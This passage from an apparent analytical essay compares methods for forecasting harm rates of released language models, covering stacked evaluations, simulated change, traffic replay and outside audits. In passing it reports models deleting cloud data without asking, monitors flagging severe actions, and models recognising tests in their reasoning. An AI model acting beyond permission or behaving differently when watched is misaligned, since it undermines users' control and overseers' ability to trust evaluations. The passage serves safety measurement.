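However, the entire gain comes from harassment. Only violent wrongdoing and harassment had predicted changes for GPT-5.4 large enough to get the lower weight, and at 1.57 and 1.53 times, both were barely over the threshold. Simulation was exactly right about violent wrongdoing, so the lower weight made that forecast worse. For harassment, simulation predicted a fall from 56.0 to 36.5, but the rate rose to 63.4. The lower weight gave a closer forecast of 48.3. Moving the threshold to 1.6 doesn't change the fitted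 weights but raises the typical error to 1.40 times, the same as for simulation alone. Even with the original threshold, using two weights gives a slightly higher average absolute error than simulation.

Eight categories are too few to settle a difference this small. The average gain in squared log error is less than half its standard error. At the same variability, the gain would reach two standard errors after about 150 independent forecasts, or 19 releases of eight categories each. Categories within a release also aren't independent, since the same change in the product or its users can affect many of them. The data provide three observations of how weights transfer between releases.

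More fundamentally, these weights vary by category, but the procedure needs weights that vary by prompt. Both candidates are single rates for all traffic, so the test cannot show whether one evaluation forecasts long conversations better and another short ones. The test also combines logarithms of rates rather than probabilities for individual responses. OpenAI could test prompt-dependent weights on data it already has. It would turn its evaluations into forecasts for single prompts, fit the weights on graded conversations from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and score the combined forecast on the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4.

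### Forecasting the change instead of the level

The third method in the table of releases multiplies the previous production rate by the simulated change, that is, by the new model's simulated rate divided by the old model's:

$$p_c=r_c\times\frac{s_c^{\text{new}}}{s_c^{\text{old}}}$$

If simulation makes a harm look half as common as it really is for both models, the error cancels in the relative change between them. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the realised 63.4 than the simulated rate of 36.5.

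This method has the lowest error of any for GPT-5.4, at 1.29 times. But it was slightly worse than plain simulation for GPT-5.1, and for GPT-5.2 it was much worse than using the previous rate as the forecast, so it is not a proven improvement. Dividing two noisy simulated rates also adds noise, which matters most for rare harms. Because it uses the same replayed conversations and has no weights to fit, a stacked forecast ought to beat it to justify the extra work.

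OpenAI's newer cards rely more on such comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed internal coding work and forecast an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring during internal use then found increases of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave 54,218 past coding tasks to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as severe and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

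Such comparisons can still be wrong if the two models react differently to the simulation. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, the reduction was 57%, so test recognition that the models stated in their reasoning does not seem to explain the result.

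### When stacking is worth the effort

A developer with traffic logs should start by replaying recent conversations and counting the harmful responses. Stacking can reduce the noise from having few harmful responses, but it can't correct for an unrealistic environment, which is the larger problem for common harms. A count of $K$ harmful responses has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 20% for 25 responses. That is well below the median error OpenAI found when replaying GPT-5.5's own traffic, which was a factor of 1.5. In a replay of 200,000 turns, 25 harmful responses correspond to a rate of 12.5 per 100,000, so stacking probably isn't worth the effort for harms at least that common.

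Self-harm, extremism and the reinforcement of delusions were all well below that rate in GPT-5.4's traffic. For these harms, the simplest way to combine replay with the previous rate is to treat that previous rate as a small number of extra observations. In the GPT-5.2 self-harm example, if the replay found two cases in 200,000 and the developer counts the previous rate of 5.5 per 100,000 as four cases in 73,000, the forecast rises from 1.3 to 2.2 per 100,000. This is still too low but closer to the realised 5.0. Evaluations are worth adding when replay yields almost no cases, or when the developer wants to know which kinds of prompt are most likely to lead to harm. OpenAI treats replay as a complement to adversarial testing for this reason.

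An expected change in the traffic mix is not a strong reason for stacking. A developer planning a launch in Brazil, for example, can give the replayed Portuguese conversations more weight and count harmful responses as before. Stacking would help only if there were too few of those conversations for a reliable count.

**Without traffic logs**, as with a first product or a model that other companies will run, the developer has no previous harm rate and no private conversations to replay. Stacking is more useful here, but the choice of labelled responses matters more than the choice of weights. Grading the model's answers to public conversations would provide labelled responses to many ordinary prompts, which safety benchmarks lack. In 100,000 such conversations, a harm as common as hate content was for GPT-5.4 would appear about 39 times. That might be enough to fit an intercept and one constant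 weight for each of two or three candidates, but it would not be enough to fit weights that depend on many prompt features.

Outside auditors can replay public conversations too, and the results are more trustworthy for comparing models than for estimating their harm rates. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would have the lower production rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable for any one category. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring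 general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

Many of the deception categories depend on a model's private reasoning, which auditors usually cannot see. In the main study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on those categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

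Two sets of aggregate figures would help an auditor more than a better way of weighting benchmarks: the previous model's production rate in each category and the table of traffic shares suggested earlier. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates were on average as good a forecast as OpenAI's own simulation. The auditor could use the traffic shares to reweight the public conversations. If the developer also publishes the counts after release, the auditor can register a stacked forecast beforehand and check whether it beats the previous model's rates.
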